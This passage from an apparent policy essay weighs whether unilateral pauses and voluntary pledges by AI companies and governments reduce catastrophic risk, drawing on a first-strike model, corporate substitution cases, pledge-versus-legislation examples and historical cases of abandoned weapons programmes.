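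*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts part of this argument in mathematical form by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, the prize that would justify a first strike is

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it doesn't. If I is 1 and π is 80%, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the necessary prize from 3.75 to 26.25. A more terrible war makes each side more willing to wait, because waiting keeps it safe. In the paper's AI race, D disappears from the equation. A side that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival's system goes wrong, so fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to wait.

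This assumes that one side's waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause by one side lowers the risk slightly when its rival is equal and much more when the side pausing is far ahead. A lead of a few months is probably too small for the larger reduction.

The cases show substitution mostly where a rival was ready to sell the same thing. Palantir and others continued Project Maven after Google left, Clearview kept supplying the police, and OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Chesterman adds that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. But falling behind does harm only when there is something to gain by being ahead. The Soviet Union built a huge secret arsenal of biological weapons but got no obvious advantage from it, because nuclear weapons still deterred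 its use. Nobody stands to gain much by making mirror bacteria first either.

Critics also say that a company that gives up a kind of work loses influence over how others do it. Google had no say in how Maven developed after it left, and it later dropped its own pledge. Amodei replies that competition for recruits pushes companies to copy each other's safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals have copied Anthropic's safety framework and its promise on evaluators, but a company can adopt both and keep building models. No rival has matched the six-week delay.

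A third objection is that voluntary pledges delay law by making it seem unnecessary. There seems to be no systematic study of this. The best supporting example is recombinant DNA, where Congress dropped more than a dozen bills while scientists pointed to guidelines that already worked. Amazon said its moratorium would give Congress time to legislate on facial recognition, but Congress passed nothing. In September 2026 Trump chose a voluntary accord over regulation. Lawmakers moved fastest on sexual deepfakes, where no respectable company had a pledge to offer as an alternative to legislation.

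However, deepfakes also had no influential defenders, which alone may explain how quickly laws against them passed. California's SB 53 suggests that pledges can help legislation, because legislators took much of it from what companies had already promised. A pledge gives legislators tested wording, and companies that already comply have less reason to object. Both effects could be real, since SB 53 adopted companies' promises to publish and report but mostly not their promises to stop.

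The MIRI team accepts that stopping alone doesn't work and proposes a coalition. Members would control the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would share computing power with countries that joined and deny chips to those that didn't, so the countries outside would be the ones at risk of falling behind. The plan needs both the United States and China as founders, and in 2026 they had agreed only to hold talks.

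### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

The table has only 16 rows, while six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, so many different explanations would fit the cases. The rows are also not independent, because Anthropic appears in several and campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately copied the campaign against landmines. Many entries depend on judgement. For example, the European ban on sexual deepfakes would count as slow if the norm against them were dated from 2017, and a historian who knows that a law passed can nearly always find a shocking event that came before it.

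The cases are also well known, and a list of well-known cases probably understates how often governments hold back, because abandoned projects get little attention. Maas, whose book Chesterman was reviewing, rejects the "epistemic and political pessimism" of those who think nobody can steer AI. The history of unbuilt weapons gives him some support. Most of the thirty or so countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons programme gave it up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty failed. Edward Teller's design for a 10,000-megaton bomb was never built.

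The historical record can overstate restraint, because a project that was too expensive or would never have worked looks like restraint afterwards. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised safety fears but were also very expensive. Many abandoned projects had a single government owner and would have earned nothing for years, which made them easier to cancel. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they develop the next, and several rivals are usually working on the same thing.
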